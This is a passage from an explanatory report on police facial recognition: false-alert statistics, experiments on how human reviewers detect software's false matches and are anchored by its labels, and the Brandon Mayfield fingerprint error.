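After the judgment, the force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the technology "highly accurate". In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, he cited 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025. The force also stresses that officers assess every alert before anyone acts on it. The 2026 record supports the accuracy claim, since 17 false alerts among 4.6 million faces is close to the 2025 rate.

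However, the police decide which alerts to count as false. Their record sorts both true and false alerts into "confirmed" and "unconfirmed", and it lists 49 unconfirmed true alerts but no unconfirmed false ones. Police therefore counted every unconfirmed alert as true. If all 49 were wrong, false alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3% of the total. The share could be higher only if some of the alerts that police say they confirmed were also wrong, and nobody outside the force has checked those.

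A correct alert shows only that the person was on the watchlist, not that police had grounds for an arrest. About 52% of the London alerts in 2026 led to an arrest, and 37% led to no action at all. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected to the force's previous annual figures, saying that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. In Western Australia, half of the alerts concerned registered sex offenders, whom officers identified and spoke to. The software's accuracy in recognising people does not settle whether such encounters justify scanning a crowd.

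The police also cannot tell from these records how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To measure that, they need to know who was in the crowd. In the early trials, they monitored the system's performance using a second watchlist that included pictures of officers and technical staff.

The few false alerts may disproportionately involve Black people. The Metropolitan Police's report for September 2024 to September 2025 counted ten, eight of which involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time, and if a quarter were, about once in 2,400 times. Even a significant imbalance would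 not show that the software was at fault, because a watchlist with many Black people on it gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match.

The low numbers of false alerts are also weak evidence that the officers' review works, because police count a false alert whether or not an officer catches it. The numbers depend on the software, the threshold and the crowd. A fairer test is the share of false alerts that officers reject before they stop someone. In the report for 2024–25, police did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged, so the review prevented at most four mistaken stops. In the trials that Fussey and Murray observed, officers rejected 16 alerts and stopped 14 people who had been wrongly matched. Even if every rejection was right, officers caught only about half of the false alerts whose outcome is known.

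The identity check in the street is the main safeguard against a false alert becoming a wrongful arrest. The person is present and can provide independent evidence by showing documents or giving a name that officers can look up. The force says that none of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. Officers had only pictures to compare when they decided that Alvi Choudhury was the burglar in the footage, so he had no chance to identify himself first.

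## Experiments on whether reviewers can catch false matches

The London trials gave only a rough measure of how well officers catch false alerts. Most field records are even less informative, because police seldom learn whether a candidate they rejected was the right person. Yet Merino and colleagues note that the Major Cities Chiefs Association, a group of American police chiefs, calls human review "arguably the most important" step in a face search in its guidelines.

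Experimenters can measure reviewers' accuracy directly because they choose the photographs and know who is in them. The simplest experiments do not show participants the software's answer, so it cannot anchor their judgment, and the results measure only how well people compare faces.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Burton, Dimmock and Salton (2026), in *Polling clerks' errors in face matching*, tested 57 people who had checked voters' photo identification at Britain's 2024 general election. The clerks judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with no time limit. They were wrong on 16% of pairs when both were studio photographs, and on 36% when one came from a student identity card and the two were taken months apart. Guessing would produce errors on 50%. Fifty students who had never done the job made about as many errors as the clerks. The researchers suspect that people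 underestimate the difficulty because they recognise friends so easily, even in bad pictures.

An overall error rate does not show which kind of error a reviewer makes. Someone who answers "different people" every time catches every false match but also rejects every true one. Psychologists therefore measure two things. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells mated pairs from non-mated pairs, and *response bias* is a leaning towards one answer whatever the pair. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

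d′ = z(share of mated pairs accepted) − z(share of non-mated pairs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero. A reviewer who accepts 84% of mated pairs and 16% of non-mated pairs has a d′ of 2. A more cautious reviewer, who accepts 50% of mated pairs and 2.3% of non-mated pairs, also has a d′ of 2. The two are equally good at telling faces apart, but the cautious one accepts innocent lookalikes about one-seventh as often and misses about three times as many culprits.

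### Choosing from a candidate list

The Australian passport office runs one-to-many searches, and staff review the candidate lists to catch people applying under a second name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs. Software from Cognitec, which also supplies Britain's police database, searched more than a million photographs for each applicant and returned the eight most similar people. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with the applicant's own previous passport photograph. They shuffled the faces so that participants could not use the order as a clue. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

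In the first experiment, 36 students got 45% of the lists for adult applicants right and 39% of those for children. In the second, three groups had 18 seconds for each list:

| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Anyone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the students and the passport staff, but would not have found any of the applicants.

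The passport staff had done the job for eight years on average and, according to White and colleagues, usually reviewed 60 lists a day. This experience gave them no measurable advantage, and longer-serving staff did no better than newer staff. Accuracy varied far more between individuals than between groups, with individual scores ranging from 20% to 85%.

The examiners overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they picked the wrong face much less often, which is the error that can put an innocent person under suspicion.

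White and colleagues used these results to estimate the combined accuracy of the software and its users. In a NIST test on 1.6 million mugshots, Cognitec's algorithm had placed the right person among the top eight in about 90% of searches. Since reviewers erred on about half of the lists, the researchers proposed halving the benchmark figure, which gives about 45%. This estimate is rough because the reviewers' error rate averages lists with and without the applicant, whereas the benchmark covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. The same calculation with the examiners' score gives about 62%.

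The experiment also made matches far more common than they are at a passport office, where perhaps one application in 400 is fraudulent. People tend to overlook what they rarely see, and White and colleagues cite laboratory work on identity checks in which people missed a larger share of mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched. False alerts are even rarer for London officers reviewing live alerts (17 of 2,878 in the 2026 record), so the officers may miss a larger share than people do in experiments.

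Reviewers also do worse with longer lists. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, gave candidate lists of different lengths to novices and experienced reviewers. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, report that the lists had 10, 50 and 100 faces in an experiment with Australian government face examiners. With 100 faces, both groups picked more wrong people, found fewer right ones, and were slower and less confident.

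Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people whose first search of the list failed often guessed. An officer who chooses the 32nd candidate, as one did in South Wales, may also be guessing.

When photographs are good, a longer candidate list rarely helps find the right person. In NIST's 2019 test, a list of fifty candidates from the Microsoft algorithm would have included the right person in only 19 more searches out of 10,000 than a list of one. The gain could be larger with poor images, because the right person is more likely to rank lower on the list.

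### Why better software leaves harder errors

In an older experiment, where people had chosen the lookalikes by hand from a small set of photographs, participants made errors on about 30% of lists. White and colleagues' participants did much worse, partly because the applicants had aged between photographs, by almost ten years on average for adults. But ageing cannot explain errors on lists that did not include the applicant, and participants made about as many errors on those lists. White and colleagues concluded that software searching a huge database finds lookalikes that are easier to mistake for the applicant.

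Another of their results is consistent with this. Participants judged 52% of lists correctly when the applicant was not white and 48% when the applicant was white, although people usually find faces of other ethnicities harder to match. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces from which to pick a close lookalike. The researchers suggest this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

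Better matching software has a similar effect. Clothier and colleagues (2024), in *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse*, compared candidate lists from an older matcher with lists from a newer one based on deep learning. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, the newer lists contained more people whom a reviewer could confuse with the person in the probe image. With these lists, reviewers were less likely to pick the right person when that person was listed, and less likely to reject the whole list when that person was absent.

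The newer software can still be worth buying, because it also puts the right person on the list more often. Suppose an old system lists the culprit in 80% of searches and reviewers then pick the right face 60% of the time, so 48% of searches succeed. A new system that lists the culprit in 95% of searches will find more culprits as long as reviewers then pick the right face at least 51% of the time. Innocent people gain less from the change, because when the culprit is not in the gallery, better software gives the reviewer a more convincing wrong match.

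Reviewers can more easily correct the software's misses than its false matches. Software may miss a true match because the person wore a mask or had an injury, which a reviewer can see and allow for. A false match at a strict threshold usually involves two people who look alike. Barragan and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, drew this distinction and argued that earlier evidence for pairing people with algorithms probably came mostly from people correcting misses. They predicted that false matches at strict thresholds would be rare but much harder for people to detect, and called for separate tests of the two kinds of error.

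### False matches from four commercial algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues ran such a test in 2026, using false matches from four commercial algorithms. They had good, passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. They then sorted the algorithm's false matches into three bands between those thresholds and took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, excluding twins. They added three mated pairs to these nine, choosing the lowest-scoring ones that still passed the strictest threshold.

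The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each saw the twelve pairs from one algorithm in random order and rated them on a seven-point scale, from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person. They had no time limit, and the researchers did not tell them the algorithm's decisions. The results below count "not sure" as a rejection. The figures for the middle band are derived from the published d′ and response bias.

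| Strictest threshold the false match passed | Wrongly accepted by reviewers | Correctly rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10% | about 90% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 21% | 79% | 1.24 |

As predicted, the false matches that got past the strictest threshold were the hardest for people to spot. At that setting, reviewers' detection rate fell from about 91% to 79%, and wrong acceptances more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection rates dropped by more than half, which doesn't match their data.

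They also report that reviewers leaned less towards "different people" in the strictest band. This results from how the researchers calculated response bias, which combined the acceptance rates for mated and non-mated pairs. Because all three bands used the same mated pairs, any rise in wrong acceptances had to shift the result. The reviewers saw the bands mixed together and could not know which band a pair came from.

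Reviewers accepted only 67% of the mated pairs, even though the software had scored all of them higher than any false match in the test. If those reviewers could overrule the software, they would reject a third of such true matches. The figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers chose difficult mated pairs and used only six different ones. Also, three-quarters of the pairs each reviewer saw were non-mated, which may have encouraged the answer "different people".

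The four algorithms were about equally accurate by the usual measures, and each missed no more than 1% of mated pairs at any of the thresholds. Their false matches were not equally easy to catch. In the strictest band, the published d′ and bias figures imply these rates of wrong acceptance:

| Algorithm | False matches that reviewers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 1.31 |
| B | 24% | 1.19 |
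| C | 29% | 1.06 |
| D | 17% | 1.44 |

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on much the same facial features as people do, and so make errors that people also make. They recommend that buyers consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well reviewers catch them. The advice is sensible, but the ranking of these four algorithms is uncertain. About 200 people reviewed each algorithm's pairs, so the averages are precise for those faces, but each rate in the table depends on only three pairs. One unusually close resemblance could move an algorithm from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

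### Strict thresholds still reduce errors

A strict threshold leaves far fewer false matches to review, so these results don't justify lowering it, even if they seem to show that it undermines human review. The next table shows what would happen if the software compared ten million non-mated pairs and reviewers wrongly accepted false matches in each band at the rates that Edakoth and colleagues measured. The study did not test pairs that pass even the one-in-a-million threshold, so the table uses the 21% rate for those few pairs.

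| False match rate at the threshold | False matches the software reports | Left after review | Share that reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 880 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 115 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 21 | 21% |

Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest cuts final errors by about 97%, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches. If reviewers accepted all ten of the hardest pairs, 29 errors would remain instead of 21. Review is worth having at every threshold because it removes most of the false matches the software lets through. The reviewers were shown the hardest false matches in each band, so they would probably catch more of the typical ones.

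A reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence for pairs in the strictest threshold band than for pairs in the loosest. If a match has an even chance of being correct before review, a reviewer who says "same person" raises that chance to about 89% with pairs like those in the loosest band. With pairs like those in the strictest band, the chance rises only to about 76%, because the reviewer accepts 67% of true matches but also 21% of false ones. An officer who treats the reviewer's agreement as confirmation is therefore most likely to overrate it when the software has produced a very close lookalike.

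Police often search without any threshold, and their reviewers may see lookalikes that are harder to tell from the culprit than any in the experiment. When the culprit is not in a gallery of 19 million, the closest lookalike is roughly a one-in-19-million resemblance, whereas the hardest false matches that Edakoth and colleagues tested were at most one in a million. The researchers expect reviewers to do even worse at thresholds stricter than one in a million, and the decline they measured to appear with candidate lists too. They leave open whether similar results hold for images of ordinary operational quality.

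### What trained examiners add

Most of these participants had no training, and police forces could reply that their own reviewers are trained. Whether training helps depends on the kind of training and the job. *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* reviews 29 published tests that compared professionals with novices and reports no significant difference in 12 of them.

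Short courses seem to achieve little. Burton and colleagues describe a study of nearly 400 people who took the kind of courses that international security agencies use. Most courses had no effect on accuracy and the longest produced very small gains, yet 93% of attendees believed they had improved. A course that leaves reviewers more confident but no more accurate could make review worse.

The evidence for specialist examiners is stronger. They beat the passport staff by 21 percentage points in White and colleagues' experiment, though only seven examiners took part. A larger and more recent study, *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes and colleagues, 2025), found that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed ordinary participants at matching a masked face to an unmasked one. Burton and colleagues caution that examiners do not always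 beat novices. It is also unknown how much of examiners' skill comes from training, since people who are naturally good with faces may be more likely to take up the work and stay in it.

A proficiency test that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes set in 2018 gives some idea of how examiners differ from other people who are good with faces. Scores on its 20 difficult pairs measure how reliably people rated two images of the same person as more alike than images of different people, and guessing would score 50%. Sixteen examiners averaged 91%, and 106 novices, most of them police officers, averaged 76%. *Super-recognisers*, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces and whom some police forces recruit to identify suspects, averaged 88%.

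The super-recognisers' errors were more dangerous than the examiners'. Almost a third were confident judgements that two different people were the same person, a mistake no examiner made. Examiners answered "inconclusive" on 9% of pairs, while super-recognisers almost never did.

Ten open-source neural networks scored about as well on the test as the super-recognisers but erred on different pairs. Among the pairs of different people, those that looked least alike to humans tended to get higher similarity scores from the networks. This is a reason to expect human review to catch errors that software makes, although the test included only seven pairs of different people.

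Even forensic examiners are less accurate when image quality is poor. Merino and colleagues cite an experiment in which forensic experts were right on 94% to 99% of the sharpest surveillance images but only 45% to 54% of the poorest.

Examiners in the European test reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes on each. At the lower threshold that British police chiefs restored in 2024, about 14,000 searches a month would return a possible match. Examining one candidate from each search at that pace would take about 6,000 hours a month, the working time of about 40 full-time examiners.

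## Experiments on showing reviewers the machine's answer

Participants in the experiments on unaided review did not know the software's answer. Police reviewers usually do, because the software has put a face on a candidate list or sent an alert. Anchoring can then make a reviewer more likely to accept a false match.

A label reading "same person" could cause wrong acceptances by shifting the reviewer's response bias, making them more willing to answer "same person" whatever the faces look like. It could also cause them by distracting the reviewer from the faces, which lowers sensitivity (d′). The table starts with a reviewer whose d′ is 2 and applies each effect in turn.

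| | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Label makes the reviewer readier to say "same" | 93% | 31% | 2 |
| Label distracts the reviewer from the faces | 69% | 31% | 1 |

Wrong acceptances nearly double in both cases, so researchers need the results for mated pairs to tell the effects apart. The difference matters because telling reviewers to examine the faces more closely helps only if the label has distracted them.

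### Labels that are often wrong

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated the screen that staff see when they supervise automated passport gates. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed different people. Each pair had the label "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% wrong and 20% "unresolved". The researchers told one group to ignore the labels and another to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

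| Instruction | Faces shown | Correct with right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The bottom right figure is the most relevant to wrongful arrests because it covers pairs wrongly labelled "same". Students spotted 69% of the pairs of different people when they decided for themselves, but 48% when the screen showed a false match. A correct "different" label hardly improved on the 69%.

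In the third experiment, students saw no wrong labels until the last third of the task, and in the first third they were told after each answer whether it was right. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. Each student saw only one such wrongly labelled pair, so the figure is imprecise. It still suggests that errors are harder to catch after a long run of correct answers, which is what a good system produces.

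Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students may have attended to the labels instead of the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. Some saw no labels, while others read that either a computer or a person had already judged each pair. Each pair carried the label "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half. The results cover the 343 who correctly judged two extra pairs of celebrities.

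| Label | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

Volunteers accepted both kinds of pair more often when the label was "same" than when it was "different", which is consistent with a shift in response bias. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, so they were apparently still looking at the faces. However, d′ was slightly lower for "same" labels than for the others, so a small loss of sensitivity is possible.

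A person's answer swayed the volunteers as easily as a computer's, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than a computer's (8%). Automation bias in this experiment was therefore ordinary anchoring. A second officer who knows what the first one decided can be swayed in the same way.

### Accurate systems and reviewers who overrule them

The labels in both studies were wrong far more often than a good face matcher would be, and following a reliable system is sensible. Carragher and Hancock (2022) therefore tested more accurate systems in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. In five experiments, people recruited online in Britain judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then 84 more with the words "Computer says" followed by "same" or "different". Half of the pairs in each set showed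 the same person.

The researchers based the answers on a real neural network. The network got every pair right, so they created errors by reversing some of its answers, usually on the pairs closest to its threshold. In all but one experiment, they told participants exactly how accurate the system was.

| What the system showed | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
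| Answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Answer and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Answer only | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Answer only, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Answer only, errors on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Answer only, errors on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every group that got the system's help improved, but would have done better by accepting all of the system's answers. Control groups that got no help did not improve in the second half, so practice does not explain the gains. Adding a similarity score made no significant difference.

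Reviewers can lower a system's accuracy by failing to correct its errors or by overruling its correct answers. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 pairs right. A reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 errors but overrules 12 of its 90 correct answers, which leaves 90 + 4 − 12 = 82 right. In the next table, only one of these two reviewer habits changes at a time.

| Reviewer | System errors corrected | Correct answers overruled | Final number right |
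|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Makes both mistakes | 4 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 82 |
| Corrects every error but still overrules 12 | 10 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 88 |
| Corrects four errors and overrules nothing correct | 4 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 94 |

A more accurate system leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that they might overrule. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the system made two errors in 84 pairs and the people using it made about 14. At least 12 of those 14 must have come from overruling correct answers. To beat the system, a participant could make no more than one error, for example by correcting both of the system's errors and overruling only one of its 82 correct answers.

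That arithmetic does not show that police should drop human review, because it counts all errors equally. Accepting a false match can put an innocent person in a cell, while rejecting a true one loses a lead. Reviewers who reject too many matches may still protect innocent people if they also reject the false ones. However, participants in the same experiment were 15 percentage points worse at recognising different people when the system wrongly labelled them "same", which is a more worrying result for innocent people.

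Carragher and Hancock expected people to do better with a system whose errors were obvious. They gave one group a system whose only errors were on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants still accepted some of these errors, and accuracy on those pairs fell below its unaided level. This group did not improve significantly more than a group whose system erred on the hardest pairs.

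Participants' average accuracy did not change when they used a system that was right only 54.8% of the time, even when they did not know how poor it was. Carragher and Hancock take this as a sign that people did not follow the system uncritically, but an unchanged average can hide substantial anchoring. If a right label raised accuracy by ten percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by ten, this system would have raised the average by only about one point. Overall accuracy also hardly changed in Howard and colleagues' experiment, although the labels changed people's answers.

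### When mismatches are rare

Half of Carragher and Hancock's pairs showed different people, but very few travellers at a border gate carry someone else's passport. Even if 10% did, an officer who always answered "same person" would be right 90% of the time without catching anyone. People tend towards that answer when mismatches are rare. Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs were, according to Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*.

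Mueller and colleagues tested whether a very accurate system would help people compare faces. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of men's faces, with a mix of ethnicities similar to London's, and 16 of the pairs were mismatches. Participants knew that about 10% would be mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. The system was right on all 160 pairs in the experiment. Participants rated each pair once without help and again after seeing the system's output. For 54 people the output was a similarity score, and for the other 56 it was only "match" or "mismatch".

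The two groups improved by about the same amount. Nobody scored 100%, although anyone could have by accepting every answer. The group that saw only labels leaned more towards "match", and this lean developed within the first 40 pairs. It appeared even in the ratings people gave before seeing the system's answer for a pair, so the system's earlier answers had apparently affected how they judged later pairs.

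Mueller and colleagues also had 111 people judge the same pairs without a system. These people leaned towards "match" about as much as those who saw bare labels, and more than those who saw scores. The rarity of mismatches may therefore have caused most of the lean, with the scores reducing it, although Mueller and colleagues conclude that bare labels bias users. The comparison is less secure because the groups came from separate experiments.

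Scores also helped people judge how far to rely on the system. People who saw scores changed their ratings least on pairs near the threshold, where the system was least certain, while those who saw only labels changed theirs as much on these pairs as on clear ones.

General trust in artificial intelligence did not predict who used the system well. Mueller and colleagues cite follow-up work to Carragher and Hancock's experiments that did find an effect of trust. Some participants in that work scored perfectly with help, so the average participant's failure to match the system does not mean that every reviewer would fall short of it.

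Officers who review London's live alerts probably face the same problem. A candidate list is different because usually at most one person on it is the culprit. Reviewers therefore have less reason to get used to answering "same person", but they are still tempted to choose someone from the list.

### Similarity scores and criminal records

Police search software may show a candidate's personal details as well as a score. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how both affect judgments, using 149 American adults recruited online. Each participant compared a picture of a suspect from a real investigation with three candidates, then did the same for a second suspect. The researchers had found the candidates by searching the internet for similar faces, so all were presumably innocent. Participants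 could choose one candidate or answer "none of them".

In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the military.

| Random information | Average likeness rating, out of 7 | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
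| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Participants rated a face as more like the suspect's when it had a high score, but they did not choose it more often. A criminal record had a small effect on the ratings, yet the candidate who had one received about half of the choices. In the task with scores, 74% of participants chose an innocent man, compared with 57% in the task with personal details.

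A criminal record can be a legitimate reason to investigate someone. But if the reviewer picks a man partly because of his record, and a detective then treats the record as support for the match, the same fact has counted as two pieces of evidence.

The experiment cannot establish that personal details sway people more than scores do. The task with scores used only white faces and the task with personal details used only Black faces. Most participants were white, so the task with personal details may have been harder for them. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read, and more than a quarter of those who chose a face in the task with personal details picked the man who had been in prison during the crime.

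Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores from reviewers, while Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing them. The two recommendations suit different tasks. In a one-to-one check, a score near the threshold is a useful warning that the result is uncertain. A search of millions of people can find a lookalike whose score is far above the threshold, which falsely reassures a reviewer who sees it. Mueller and colleagues' system made no errors, so their experiment could not test whether scores help people catch a false match.

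### Judging first and combining the answers afterwards

If reviewers judge the faces before they see the machine's answer, that answer cannot anchor them. A computer can then combine the two judgements (researchers call this *fusion*), for example by averaging the reviewer's rating with the system's score.

Fusion works because people and machines make partly different errors. Suppose their errors are independent and both judgements are on the same scale, with equal weight. Adding them adds the two signals in full, while the errors partly cancel and grow only by the square root of two:

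combined d′ = (reviewer's d′ + system's d′) ÷ √2

Carragher and Hancock's participants had a d′ of about 1.6 without help, and the system, which was 92.9% accurate, had a d′ of 2.93. The formula gives a combined d′ of 3.2, which corresponds to about 94.5% accuracy if there is no response bias. People who saw that system's answers before judging were only 81% to 84% accurate.

With the 97.6% accurate system, whose d′ was 3.96, the formula gives a combined d′ of 3.93, so the reviewer adds nothing. Equal weighting helps only when the reviewer's d′ is at least 41% of the system's. Giving the better judge more weight would relax that limit. Real gains would be smaller than the formula predicts, because pairs that are hard for people tend to be hard for software too. Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between people's accuracy on mated pairs and the scores their network gave those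 pairs.

The main evidence for combining judgments comes from Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. They gave a difficult test to forensic examiners, other professional reviewers, super-recognisers, fingerprint examiners and students, and ran four algorithms on it. The newest algorithm scored above the median forensic examiner. Averaging several examiners' ratings was substantially more accurate than using one examiner's. Carragher and Hancock report that combining people's judgments with an algorithm's could also be more accurate than either alone. Fysh and Bindemann describe an earlier study by O'Toole and colleagues in which combining human and machine decisions gave nearly perfect results.

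*Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) supports these results. It also found, using data from experts and non-experts, that two judges gain more from combining their answers when they are closer in accuracy. People could be much less accurate than the machine and still improve the result, as the formula predicts, but not everyone improved it. Combining the machine's answers with those of only the people likely to help was more accurate than using the machine alone or combining it with everybody.

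Police searches are harder to arrange this way because the software chooses the candidates, so the reviewer knows that it rated each face as similar to the probe image. A person and the software are also most likely to make the same mistake on lookalikes from a huge gallery, and fusion cannot correct a mistake they share.

The rest of the machine's answer can still be hidden. Stewart and Kukucka propose removing scores and personal details, shuffling the candidates, and adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as similar-looking people who died before it was committed. A reviewer who picks one of these faces has certainly made an error, so the police can measure how often reviewers make such errors. Alternatively, the reviewer could record a judgement before seeing the score, and then document any change. A second reviewer should not know what the first one decided.

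The bias that Mueller and colleagues found in first ratings suggests that judging first protects a reviewer from the machine's answer on the current pair, but not from expectations built up over the previous hundred pairs. None of these studies tested the complete procedure in a working police unit.

### Volunteers and police staff

Apart from the work on fusion, these experiments used students, paid volunteers and people recruited online, who had nothing at stake. Police staff may take more care. They may also come to trust a system they use every day and find usually right, and would then overrule fewer of its correct answers but miss more of its errors. Carragher and Hancock call for tests on people who use face recognition at work.

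Volunteers may be reasonable stand-ins for untrained police users. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Experience may not protect much against bias. In the only direct comparison of experts and novices that Stewart and Kukucka know of, misleading information swayed experienced crime scene investigators as much as students.

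Volunteers represent forensic examiners less well than they represent any other group of reviewers. In Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, examiners used the whole range of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. The examiners' caution should reduce false matches, but it is not evidence that they resist anchoring. Fingerprint examiners are also trained specialists, and they are prone to it.

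The photographs may affect how much reviewers rely on the machine's answer as much as who the reviewers are. Labels swayed Carragher and Hancock's participants most on the hardest pairs, and Mueller and colleagues report that Barragan and colleagues found a stronger effect when masks covered part of the face. A reviewer with a blurred still from a shop camera has less information than most of these volunteers had, and so more reason to rely on the machine.

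## The Brandon Mayfield fingerprint error

In 2004, three experienced FBI fingerprint examiners and an outside expert matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to the wrong man, Oregon lawyer Brandon Mayfield. They had the specialist training that most volunteers in the face experiments lacked. The US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, published a review of the error in 2006. By then Spanish police had identified the man who left the print, so the reviewers could check his finger for each feature the examiners thought they had seen.

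### From Madrid to Oregon

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found two usable fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. They sent digital images of these and other prints abroad through Interpol.

At the FBI Laboratory, a supervisor named Terry Green marked seven features on one of the prints from the bag, the probe image, so that software could search for similar prints. These features, which examiners call *points*, are places where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. The FBI's databases held the prints of more than 47 million people, and a search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth. His prints were in the gallery because police had arrested him as a teenager for car burglary, a charge that was later dismissed.

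Green decided that Mayfield's left index finger had made the print and, as was normal, stopped comparing the other candidates. FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Green's unit chief, Michael Wieners, chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, who knew Green's conclusion and agreed with it. Wieners also agreed, without doing a full examination. The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's finger. Wieners later said this gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that this part came from a separate touch. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but did not have time to finish.

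The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found nothing linking him to the bombings and no record that he had travelled abroad. The FBI's sworn statement to the court suggested that he had used false travel documents. Officials had drafted that theory before they searched his home, and the Inspector General found that their only evidence for it then was the fingerprint. They were using the match to explain why they could find no independent evidence for the match.

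### The Spanish dissent and Mayfield's release

On 13 April, Spanish examiners reported that their own comparison of the print with Mayfield's was negative. Two days later, the FBI Laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match, before asking why the Spanish disagreed. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's reasoning. The Spanish had found eight similar points, but also several differences, including in the upper left area. They agreed to look again. The FBI told the court that the Spanish "felt satisfied" with the identification, although Spanish officials later denied having agreed with it.

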